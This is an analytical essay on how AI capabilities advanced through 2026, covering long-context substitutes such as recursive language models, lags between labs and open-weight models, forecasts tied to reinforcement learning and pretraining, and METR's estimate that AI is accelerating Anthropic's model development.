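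Recursive language models, which Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab developed at MIT, keep long text outside the context window. A program stores the text as a variable, and the model writes code to search it, cut it into sections and pass each section to another copy of the model. The main model then combines the copies' answers, which are also stored as variables. The Batch's *Nvidia’s Open Salvo, OpenAI’s Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices* reports that GPT-5 scored 91.3% with this method on BrowseComp+, a test whose questions require many documents. A GPT-5 agent that summarised its context scored 70.5%, and GPT-5 alone could not answer because the documents exceeded its window.

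The OOLONG-PAIRS results are more revealing because the plain model failed even on text that fit easily in its window. At 32,000 tokens, less than a tenth of GPT-5's window, it scored almost 0%, while the recursive version scored 58%. A larger window could not have helped the plain model. The recursive version still scored about 50% at a million tokens. The recursive method also depends on the model's ability to write useful code and divide up a problem. With Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, it scored only 5.2%.

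These substitutes already let models work on material far larger than any window. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 took a day to carry out a migration across the 50-million-line codebase of the payments company Stripe. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is ten tokens per line, which would make the codebase about 500 million tokens, or 500 times Fable 5's window. The model must have worked on the parts it needed without holding the whole codebase in context.

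Cost gives developers another reason to keep contexts short. OpenAI doubles GPT-6 Astra's input prices when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. Rereading a stored history of a million tokens costs $2 per step, or $200 over 100 steps, while rereading a 100,000-token summary costs $10 over the same 100 steps. A longer window is still useful when summaries lose something important, but for many jobs it is only a convenience for a capable agent.

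### Context as a way of learning on the job

Substitutes for a longer context window might not be enough for continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills after training. What a model learns about a particular job has to be in its context or in records it can read. Nesov argues that very long contexts could provide this ability without a new learning method, assuming 40,000 tokens a day, or about 44 million over three years.

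The total depends heavily on what counts as experience. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates about 100,000 tokens a day for reading and thinking, or roughly 35 million a year. If the model instead has to record its screen twice a second, at 250 tokens per image, a million tokens cover 33 minutes and ten million cover less than six hours. An eight-hour day then takes 14.4 million tokens, 360 times Nesov's figure.

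Nesov thinks the model would need to remember all this only about as well as a person remembers a book read a year ago, keeping the skills but not the wording. Nesov also expected that if useful context lengths failed to improve, public evidence of this would probably appear in 2026. Useful context lengths did improve on MRCR and GraphWalks, so the idea has passed an early test. But these benchmarks measure how well a model finds and follows information, not whether it gets better at a job after reading a year of records about it.

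Dwarkesh Patel doubts that current methods are close to learning as people do. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a lab could easily train a model to do this. Patel objects that each laboratory prepares slides in its own way and every job contains many such small tasks, so building a training process for each would not be worthwhile. People pick these tasks up from experience and a few comments.

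The labs pay for training environments that teach models to use web browsers and spreadsheets. Patel also argues that this would be pointless if models could soon learn such skills at work. The argument is stronger for skills specific to one company than for common tools. Patel accepts that it makes sense to teach common tools once during training so that every copy of the model can use them. Patel expects gradual progress and thinks human-level continual learning may take another five to ten years.

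Steven Byrnes questions the context window more directly, arguing that models struggle when a task depends on many interconnected ideas that aren't on the internet and so have to be in the context. A new employee may be slower than a model for the first few minutes, but spends months learning how the company's systems, people and constraints fit together. If a model can't learn this from its context, a window a hundred times as long would give it more facts without an understanding of how they fit together.

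Byrnes makes an exception for long jobs that one worker could hand to another at any moment, which he expects models to manage. In such a job, Bob, an equally able newcomer, could take over from Alice after a short talk and a look at her notes. Stripe's migration may have been one, since notes and tests can record which files are finished. Byrnes thinks much valuable work is different, because Bob would need months to acquire Alice's experience.

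Epoch AI partly accepts this objection, agreeing that a text summary can lose tacit knowledge, which people have but can't easily write down. It suggests that a model could use idle time to reorganise what it has recently seen, or store experience in a more compact form than text. Reinforcement learning could then train the model to use that store. One obstacle is cost, which led Google not to release a ten-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Another is slower research, because an experiment on month-long tasks can take a month to produce a result. Models have also lost track of simple simulated businesses well before their context windows were full.

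None of this could have produced much of the progress since 2024, because leading models still have windows of about a million tokens, or 25 days at Nesov's rate. A fair test for future models would compare two copies of the same agent on the same job, one with a year of the company's records and one with a short handover note. If the copy with the records did much better, and kept improving as the records grew, context would be substituting for some of the learning people do on the job.

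## How far apart the labs are, and whether the gap is only delay

Claim (c) says that differences between labs are small and mostly delay. Testing it means turning a gap on a capability index into a length of time. The simplest way is to divide:

lag in years = gap in points / points the frontier gains per year.

The frontier rose by roughly 8 points a year before the 2024 speedup and roughly 15 after it. A lab that trails by five points is 7.5 months behind at the earlier pace and 4 months behind at the later one.

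Another way is to look up when a leading model first reached the follower's score. The two methods can give very different answers just after the leading score jumps. In the October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch AI's index, level with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released on 1 September. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, eight points above Argon. Division put Argon about six months behind, which is an estimate of how long Google would need to close the gap at the usual pace. Look-up put it only ten weeks behind, counting from the release of Fable 5.1.

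Neither method is precise. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 a score of 158.6, with an interval from 156.4 to 165.9. At 15 points a year, that interval spans more than seven months of progress, so a measured lag of a month or two may not be real.

If lab B is simply late by a time L, its score on every kind of task k follows lab A's earlier score:

S_B,k(t) = S_A,k(t − L).

The two curves then have the same slope, and B later acquires every strength A has. If L is fixed, B can never take the lead. When the lead changes, the labs must be late on different things at different times, which the claim allows. Lasting differences would appear as unequal slopes or as specialities that persist across model generations.

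### When the labs adopted reasoning models

The table shows when each lab released its first full reasoning model after OpenAI's o1-preview, which came out on 12 September 2024 and scored 135.2. The dates and scores come from two versions of Epoch AI's data.

| Lab | Model | Date | Days after o1-preview | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 139.3 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 21 January 2025 | 131 | 135.9 |
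| xAI | Grok 3 mini | 19 February 2025 | 160 | 140.7 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 | 141.6 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B | 5 March 2025 | 174 | – |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 573 | 154.6 |

Every lab here except Meta followed within six months. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google had shown experimental versions in November and December 2024, so they understood the method even sooner.

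Adopting reasoning late need not leave a lab far behind. Meta adopted it more than a year after its rivals, yet with Muse Spark it trailed by no more than many early adopters did. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025 without long reasoning, scored almost ten points below o1. A year later, Muse Spark came within about three points of the leader, GPT-5.4 Pro, and matched a score that OpenAI had first reached four months earlier. Muse Spark was a new family of models, so reasoning was not the only change.

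Nesov used the chatbots that came before reasoning models to estimate how long a lab needs to turn a proven idea into a leading model. Nesov thought that only Anthropic caught up with OpenAI in that period, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet after about a year and a half, and that Google took more than two years to produce its first credible frontier chatbot, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nesov therefore expected that labs would need about two years to learn to do reinforcement learning well, and would get there some time in 2026 or 2027.

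The adoption dates don't contradict this, because releasing a first reasoning model is much easier than taking the lead with one. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that put it ahead on its own figures, 19 months after o1-preview, which is within Nesov's range. Google doesn't fit the range well, since Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the top of Epoch AI's index in spring 2025, about seven months after o1-preview. The estimate also depends on what counts as catching up. On Epoch's index, Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 after 352 days, months before the model Nesov counts.

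### Do the lags stay the same?

The time each lab took to match a particular OpenAI model is a steadier test. In the next table, the targets are o1 (December 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025), and a score within one point counts as a match.

| Lab | Matched o1 with | Days | Matched GPT-5 with | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 113 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
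| DeepSeek | R1 (May 2025) | 162 | V4 Pro | 260 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 204 | no match by 17 April 2026 | over 253 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 220 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 236 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking | 324 | Kimi K2.6 | 256 |

Google's and Alibaba's second lags were about as long as their first, as expected if the gap were only delay. Moonshot's lag shrank, while DeepSeek's and xAI's grew. The one-point rule affects Anthropic most. Without it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet narrowly misses o1's score and Anthropic's first lag becomes 156 days.

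Most of the labs have also improved at similar rates. From an early reasoning model to the latest one in spring 2026, Epoch AI's scores rose by about 11 points a year at OpenAI, 12 at Moonshot, and 13 at Anthropic and Google. With so few models and such wide intervals, the true rates could be the same. xAI improved much more slowly, from 147.1 with Grok 4 in July 2025 to 148.9 with Grok 4.3 Beta nine months later, or little more than 2 points a year. A shortage of compute is unlikely to be the reason, because Epoch AI's speculative estimates give Grok 4 more than seven times GPT-5's training compute. xAI had also adopted reinforcement learning early and on a large scale, so its slow progress is hard to describe as a delay in making the changes the labs have in common.

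### Who took the lead

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days. Seventeen models then led it between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. The longest of these later leads, o1's, lasted 98 days, so no lab could stay ahead for long without releasing a better model.

But the leading model often changed without the leading lab changing. By the same scores, OpenAI held the record for nearly all of September 2024 to June 2026, usually by replacing its own model. Google took the record from it twice, with Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few weeks in spring 2025 and with Gemini 3 Pro for 23 days from 18 November. Epoch AI also counts any rise in the top score, however small, as a change of lead, and some of these rises were well within the margin of error.

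In November 2025, users' view of which model was best changed more often than the index record did. Willison counted five changes that month, though he lists five models in turn, which makes only four changes. The index record changed once, when Gemini 3 Pro overtook GPT-5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5, which most practitioners considered the best model for the next couple of months, scored almost four points below Gemini 3 Pro on the index.

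Both rankings support the view that the labs were only months apart, but they order the models differently, which is evidence that the differences are not only delay. Programmers preferred a model about three months behind on the general index, presumably because it was better at the work they wanted done.

### Similar scores from different training

In mid-2025, three labs had models that scored within about a point of one another. Grok 4 scored 147.4, o3 146.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 146.2. If the labs were all following the same curve, driven mainly by scaled reinforcement learning, models with similar scores should have been trained with similar amounts of it.

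The labs apparently took different routes to similar scores. OpenAI built o3 by applying a great deal of reinforcement learning to an old base model. SemiAnalysis estimates that Google used less than 5% as much computation on post-training Gemini 2.5 Pro as on pretraining it, and that the share for Gemini 3 was larger but still small compared with other labs'. Nesov guessed that the two stages used almost equal amounts for Grok 4. These are outsiders' estimates, and a small share of a very large pretraining run can still be a lot of computation. But if they are even roughly right, better pretraining can substitute for reinforcement learning over a range of several years' work, and equal scores are weak evidence that two labs took the same route.

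In early 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team, like Google, used only about 5% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining. Google had a model at the frontier, but Qwen's low share looks more like delay, because SemiAnalysis describes most Chinese labs as still early in scaling up reinforcement learning.

Labs buy or build their reinforcement learning tasks privately, so their choice of tasks could create lasting differences. SemiAnalysis believes that Anthropic works with more than a dozen suppliers, often as their first customer and sometimes on exclusive terms, and that coding remains central to its purchases. OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more in total, across more fields. Google's teams buy separately, and Google also owns office programs, such as Docs and Sheets, that other labs have to imitate in practice environments. Some suppliers sell environments to several labs, which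 tends to narrow the differences. SemiAnalysis thinks access to such environments played a large part in the improvement of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6.

The labs' specialities have persisted so far. In 2025, Ho and colleagues found Claude models better at coding than their overall ability predicted. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee, autumn 2026) reported the same strength on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, and set a record of 170 on the mathematics version. Fable 5.1 led on the software engineering version, 167 to 164.

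No single delay L can describe that pair, because OpenAI would have to be ahead in mathematics and behind in software engineering. Each skill could have its own delay, and three points is only about two months of progress. But a claim that allows a separate delay for every lab and skill would fit almost any set of scores.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for the next generation of models in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, which used a different set of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was bad at software engineering. OpenAI had trained its models on programming tasks for well over a year by then, so it had not simply failed to adopt what Anthropic was doing.

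### Unequal access to hardware

Labs also differ in the chips they can use. The memory in a tightly linked group of chips limits how large a model a lab can run cheaply. In late 2025, Nesov described what each lab probably had.

| Lab | System | Memory per group | Nesov's timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Trillium | 8 TB | in use by late 2025 |
| Anthropic | Amazon's Trainium 2 Ultra | 6 TB | in use by late 2025 |
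| OpenAI | Nvidia eight-chip servers | 0.6–1.4 TB | until it had enough 72-chip racks |
| OpenAI and xAI | Nvidia 72-chip racks | 14–20 TB | early 2026 for xAI, mid to late 2026 for OpenAI |
| Google and Anthropic | Ironwood | 50 TB | very large buildout during 2026 |

OpenAI needed more racks than xAI because it had far more users. It might train a large model early, but it would have to charge more for it or restrict its use. This could help explain why the labs used different mixes of training. Google and Anthropic could serve bigger base models, while OpenAI had a stronger reason to improve a small one through reinforcement learning.

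Unequal hardware would be one more form of delay if each lab received the same class of machine a year apart, but Nesov expected a less regular pattern. OpenAI would catch up in 2026, then fall behind again until 2028 or 2029 because Google and Anthropic would be serving models perhaps ten times as large. This would not happen if OpenAI got enough of Google's chips or another alternative to Nvidia's. There is little sign yet of OpenAI falling behind again. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names those two models as the leaders on Epoch AI's index. But Nesov expected the much larger models only at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

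### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The model scored about eight points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, then two months old, on Anthropic's own version of the capability index. Anthropic's models had previously taken about half a year to gain that much.

Anthropic's estimate of the change in pace depended on where it placed the break in its trend. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with a break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with a break at Opus 4.6. The second estimate depends almost entirely on one model. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after the announcement, was back on the old trend.

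A lab cannot overtake a rival by only repeating the rival's progress. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and withheld the details as sensitive, so outsiders can't tell whether it had scaled up reinforcement learning further, improved pretraining or found something new. If the gains came from an advance that rivals lacked, the labs really did differ, even if those rivals later made the same discovery and the gap came to look like delay.

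How soon a rival caught up with Mythos Preview is uncertain, because the model has no score on the public index. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released publicly in June, is a possible stand-in and scored 161.0. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had already scored 161.3 on 23 April. If Mythos Preview was no better than Fable 5, OpenAI matched it within 16 days.

Alternatively, adding Anthropic's eight points to Opus 4.6's public score of 155.6 gives 163.6. GPT-5.5 Pro falls short of that, and so does GPT-5.6 Sol, which Lee puts at 162. By this estimate, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the first OpenAI model to pass it, five months after the announcement. Even this calculation combines two versions of the index and a score read from a chart. The jump was large for Anthropic, but a rival probably caught up between two weeks and five months later, a lag no longer than many of those in the tables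 above.

It also did not appear in the public ranking that month. Opus 4.7, the best Claude model generally available, scored 156.3, behind GPT-5.4 Pro's 157.9. Anyone comparing products would have concluded that Anthropic was about a month behind, although it may have been several months ahead.

### The order in late 2026

By October the leading labs were close together. Mantell and Stewart reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top of Epoch AI's index, and that Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the frontier than any Google model had been since February. Google's lag therefore grew and then shrank within eight months, which fits irregular release dates better than a fixed delay.

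Another index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, gave a different order. It scored Opus 5.5 at 58, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55, and Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). On this index Moonshot, a Chinese lab, was briefly ahead of both OpenAI and Google.

In November, Fable 5.2 took the lead on both indices, and GPT-6.2 Astra was also near the top of Epoch AI's index. Google responded by releasing Gemini 4 Neon, which Kan and colleagues call an impressive improvement but still consider overrated. The six-month gap calculated by division for Gemini 4 Argon was therefore probably out of date within weeks.

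O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index after generating 275 million tokens, almost four times the median for competing systems. An average task took 45 minutes and cost $26.54. Part of the model's lead may therefore come from longer thinking.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, provide a longer record of how far followers lag. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag for each major release by counting back from the day its weights became public to the first public proprietary model that scored at least as high on an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time.

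| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

R1 was released 130 days after o1-preview. Since 2024 the lag has risen and fallen without a clear trend, although the methods behind the models have changed a great deal.

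On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337, against 368 for Fable 5.2. Its lag had grown to 93 days because the model had not changed for a month. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) explains that it is a further post-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released in July. Moonshot cut its lag at release from 95 days to 64 without pretraining a new base model, which is slight evidence that post-training can close a gap by itself. The lag at release would have been 52 days if Moonshot had published the weights when it began selling access in October.

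Other estimates are mostly longer:

- Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and eight points between January and mid-2026. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI had put it at three months and seven points. At 15.5 points a year, eight points would take six months, so the lag in months again depends on the method.
- In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model of October 2026 level with the top closed models of six to seven months earlier.
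- *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public data but eight to ten months on private ones.

Open-weight models trail by more on private benchmarks than on public ones, which suggests that their developers prepare them more closely for known tests, or that what the models learned transfers less well to unfamiliar ones. Either way, public benchmark scores can make a trailing lab look about four months closer to the leaders than it is.

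Copying is one possible reason the gap looks like a delay, since a lab can start collecting a stronger model's answers for distillation as soon as that model is on sale. If collecting the answers and retraining takes three months, the follower will trail by about three months whatever caused the leader's gains, and its score curve will look like the leader's shifted to the right. Such a curve is evidence of delay, but it doesn't show that the follower adopted the leader's methods, or how much any particular lab has copied.

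A shortage of chips can produce the same shape. US export controls restrict Chinese labs' access to the most advanced AI chips. Suppose a follower has 1/k of the leader's training compute and both labs become g times as efficient each year. The follower then reaches the leader's level after

lag = ln(k) / ln(g) years,

even if it adopts every new method on the same day. With the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, halving the follower's share of compute adds about 4.6 months. A constant disadvantage produces a constant lag, and a growing one a growing lag.

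Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro used about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations and GPT-5 perhaps 6.6 × 10²⁵, or 6.8 times as many. For that ratio, the formula predicts a lag of nearly 13 months, but V4 Pro came within a point of GPT-5 after eight and a half months. DeepSeek may have been more efficient than OpenAI or have learned from other labs' models, or the GPT-5 estimate, which Epoch AI marks as speculative, may be too high.

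Chip controls can't fully explain the open-weight lag, since Amazon is an American company with its own chips and Amazon's Ergo trailed by almost twice as long as Kimi K3.1 Pro did on 3 December. The lag could also grow beyond a few months. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs may gain a clear technical advantage by running reinforcement learning directly on feedback from their users. A developer whose models run on other people's machines sees much less of that feedback, and it couldn't make up the shortfall just by waiting.

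All these lags are measured between released models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If the leader holds a finished model for four months and the follower releases its model immediately, a true lag of seven months looks like three. If both wait equally long, the public lag matches the true one.

A developer that had just matched Fable 5.1 was probably further behind Anthropic's best internal model than behind its products. Fable 5.2 was eight points above Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index, or about six months of progress at the usual pace. On Anthropic's own index, the company's best internal model in November was 11.7 points above Fable 5.1, or about nine months of progress. The two indices are not interchangeable, so the comparison is rough.

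## What each account predicts for the next phase

All the explanations fit much of the record up to 2025, partly because people worked them out after seeing it. They differ more in their predictions, and several forecasts from 2025 and early 2026 can now be checked against what happened.

### The limit on catching up

If reinforcement learning produced fast gains because it started from a tiny share of training compute, its growth has to slow once that share is large. Suppose a lab has a fixed training budget, spends 1% of it on reinforcement learning and raises that spending tenfold each year. After t years, the share is

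0.01 × 10ᵗ,

which is 10% after one year and the whole budget after two. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the budget.

Amodei said that performance rises with the logarithm of the amount of reinforcement learning, so a forecast of compute also gives a forecast of scores. Suppose each tenfold increase adds 10 points to some index, and reinforcement learning compute grows tenfold a year within a fixed budget. It then adds 10 points in each of the first two years and none in the third, because it has filled the budget. If the budget grows, the limit arrives later, and gains slow instead of stopping. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, puts the historical growth of training compute at three- to fourfold a year. At 3.5-fold, reinforcement learning's share of the budget rises only 2.9-fold a year and takes about 4.4 years to fill it. After that, the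 yearly gain falls from 10 points to 5.4. These estimates cover only compute, and a lab that finds better training recipes or tasks can keep improving after its spending levels off.

In 2025, Nesov guessed that reinforcement learning had almost caught up with pretraining at the leading labs. If the speedup ended soon, it would have advanced the long-run trend in time horizons only once, by less than a year. At the old doubling time of seven months, a full year's advance makes horizons about 3.3 times as long as they would otherwise be. Nesov also expected training compute to grow more slowly after the one-gigawatt data centres of 2026, so models would not reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks until around 2030 to 2032.

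*METR Time Horizons* makes a similar forecast, but starts later and from a faster growth rate. Its best guess is that growth starts to slow in 2026 and the doubling time returns to seven months in 2027. By then, two years of doubling every 3.5 months would have produced 6.9 doublings instead of 3.4, making horizons about ten times as long as on the old trend. This is a one-time gain equal to two years of growth on the old trend, more than twice Nesov's gain.

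The slowdown has not happened. The record on Epoch AI's public index rose by 20 points between November 2025 and November 2026, about 1.3 times as fast as it had risen since 2024. Early in the year, one reply to the post reported that progress after o3 had returned to the old slope when the threshold was 80% success instead of 50%. But the METR estimates available then were noisy, and the index has shown no such change since.

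Reinforcement learning may have contributed less in 2026 while another cause, such as better pretraining, contributed more, so this missed prediction does not refute the arithmetic. If reinforcement learning instead kept accelerating, labs must have found much better tasks or recipes, because a small starting share can no longer explain the acceleration.

Nesov's statements with specific dates about labs and hardware have been more accurate than the forecast of a slowdown. Anthropic took the lead within the time Nesov expected rivals to need, though it is too early to judge the forecast that OpenAI will fall behind again. However, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speedup, so hardware seems to explain less of the pace of progress than Nesov's reasoning suggests.

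### Costlier answers

Ord expects further gains from reinforcement learning to become expensive and gains from longer thinking to make every answer cost more. *METR Time Horizons* concludes that if he is right about the main cause, progress will soon return to its pre-2024 pace, because nobody can multiply the length of reasoning indefinitely. An average task on Artificial Analysis's index cost $26.54 with Claude Fable 5.2. Three more tenfold increases in thinking would bring that to about $26,500 unless tokens became cheaper.

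The forecast of a slower pace, which this account shares with the catch-up account, has been wrong so far. The forecast of costlier use looks better, though the evidence is only one expensive model. Greenblatt's measure, the cost of a job as a share of what a human would charge, would be a fair test. If that share stays level while abilities grow, longer thinking is not the main cause of the growth.

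### A loss of 0.70

According to overfeed.news, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. At that level, a model gives the correct token an average probability of about one half. He also thinks another "avalanche" of fundamental pretraining advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

When OpenAI will reach the window depends on which past trend continues. The table assumes that 0.76 was still OpenAI's best loss when Pachocki's article appeared in November 2026.

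| Yearly fall in loss | Reaches 0.70 | Reaches 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156 (since February 2026) | April 2027 | May 2027 |
| 0.04 (average since GPT-4) | May 2028 | November 2028 |
| 0.022 (before February 2026) | August 2029 | July 2030 |

gw's account, in which OpenAI was making up for two lost years, implies that the first row is too optimistic. A loss near 0.70 by spring 2027 would count against gw and for a lasting improvement in pretraining.

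The predicted date is easier to check than the predicted abilities. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. "Transformative" could describe almost any strong model, so the capability index is a better test. At the rate implied by GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, a drop in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would add about 21 points to the index, more than a year of usual progress in under five months. That rate has already overestimated the gain once, for GPT-5.5. If loss reaches 0.70 and the index again rises only at its usual pace, loss will be a poor guide to what finished models can do, though it may still be useful inside a lab.

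### Greenblatt's argument from the trend

In 2025, some people argued that labs had scaled up reinforcement learning on poor tasks, and that good tasks would soon bring a burst of progress. Ryan Greenblatt disagreed because he thought labs had been acquiring better tasks throughout late 2024 and 2025, so the trend already included the gains from them. On this view, a steady trend is the sum of many advances that each look huge to the people who make them, and progress would slow without more of these advances.

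Greenblatt counted perhaps two advances in about twenty years that had clearly broken the trend. One was deep learning at scale, starting with the image-recognition model AlexNet, and the other may have been generative pretraining, starting with GPT-1. He thought reinforcement learning and reasoning models had raised progress only somewhat above trend. He also doubted that labs could gain much by fixing botched training runs, because he estimated that even a fourfold gain in effective compute would be worth only about half a year of progress. If gw is right about OpenAI, that estimate was too low for at least one lab.

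Greenblatt had expected AI progress to be a bit slower in 2026 than in 2025, because 2025 had used up some easy gains from reinforcement learning and some of its progress came from spending more relative to human costs. By March 2026 he expected it to be a good deal faster, as he explains in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had beaten his expectations, and Opus 4.6 beat them again. He also expected a large increase in training compute, probably mostly for pretraining. His probability that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 rose from about 15% to just under 30%.

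One specific error he identifies is that he expected time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they seem to be about 20 times as long. A lab can use such tasks for reinforcement learning, and the finished model can write its own tests and keep correcting its work until it passes. If the model is good enough at noticing and fixing mistakes, the length of the task no longer matters much. The error therefore supports both the reinforcement learning account and the longer-thinking account, and suggests that on these tasks they describe parts of one process.

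Greenblatt found judgement improving more slowly, especially in fields with little reinforcement learning. He suspects that judgement in those fields depends mostly on pretraining, which he thought had been progressing at a half or a third of the pace of AI overall. The pretraining account therefore also predicts that a large fall in loss would improve judgement on work that no computer can grade.

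Even the revised view was too cautious about the speedup. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, while METR estimated about twofold for Anthropic. The argument from the trend therefore failed as a forecast of the overall pace. The narrower point about training tasks may still hold, because Greenblatt's reasons for expecting faster progress were mostly unrelated to them.

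### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published forecasts on 14 January 2026 and revisited one of them on the blog Planned Obsolescence within weeks. The best model then had a time horizon of about five hours on METR's software tasks. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra forecast 24 because recent progress might have been faster. Cotra gave an 80% chance that the figure would exceed about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40.

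METR then estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, more than double the previous record, but Cotra gave more weight to the model's results on individual tasks. Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in the suite that would take a person more than eight hours. She now guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by December.

The 24-hour forecast was almost certainly too low, though METR's old suite could not confirm this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's estimate of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which was near the limit of what METR could measure. The forecast mostly extended the long-run trend, so its failure is evidence that the faster pace since 2024 was more than a brief deviation.

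In January, Cotra also named an easier and a harder task in each of five fields. She gave the easier tasks an 80% chance of being achieved in 2026 and the harder ones 20%. She scored these predictions as of 13 August in a second post on Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Field | Task at 80% | By August | Task at 20% | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, at the level of a ten-year-old | Done | Slay the Spire 2, at the level of a practised top player | Not done |
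| Logistics | A child's birthday party | Unclear | A wedding with 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | A four-minute story that makes sense | Close | A film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Game design | A passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | An outstanding text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | The hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | A paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

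At these probabilities, about five of the ten should happen by the end of the year (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). By mid-August about four had, counting the visual novel and the mathematics paper, which Cotra considers achieved in spirit. That is four fifths of the expected total in three fifths of the time, or about a third faster than forecast; Cotra estimates 30% to 50%.

Progress in mathematics was furthest ahead of schedule, while logistics and video were roughly on schedule. The reinforcement learning account would predict this pattern, because a computer can check a formal proof, while planning a wedding depends on reliability and judgement. The mathematics results also fit Pachocki's account, since he links OpenAI's best ones to a base model with a loss of 0.76. Cotra had also chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which favours AI.

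### AI that does AI research

The joint explanation leaves out AI systems that help build their successors. These systems would speed up improvements in both reinforcement learning and pretraining, so they aren't competing explanations in the usual sense. *METR Time Horizons* named faster research inside the labs as one way its predicted slowdown might not happen.

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside study of this. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, mostly for data analysis.

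They estimate that progress since October 2025 has been roughly twice as fast as in the 19 months before it. Those months already include the rise of reasoning models, so this speedup comes on top of the one in 2024. On Anthropic's version of the capability index, the new pace is 1.9 times the old one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable choices in the analysis give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

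The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other labs' models. A third possibility, which matters more for claim (c), is that Anthropic really did speed up more than its rivals.

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speedup. For a twofold speedup, 80% on a logarithmic scale is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

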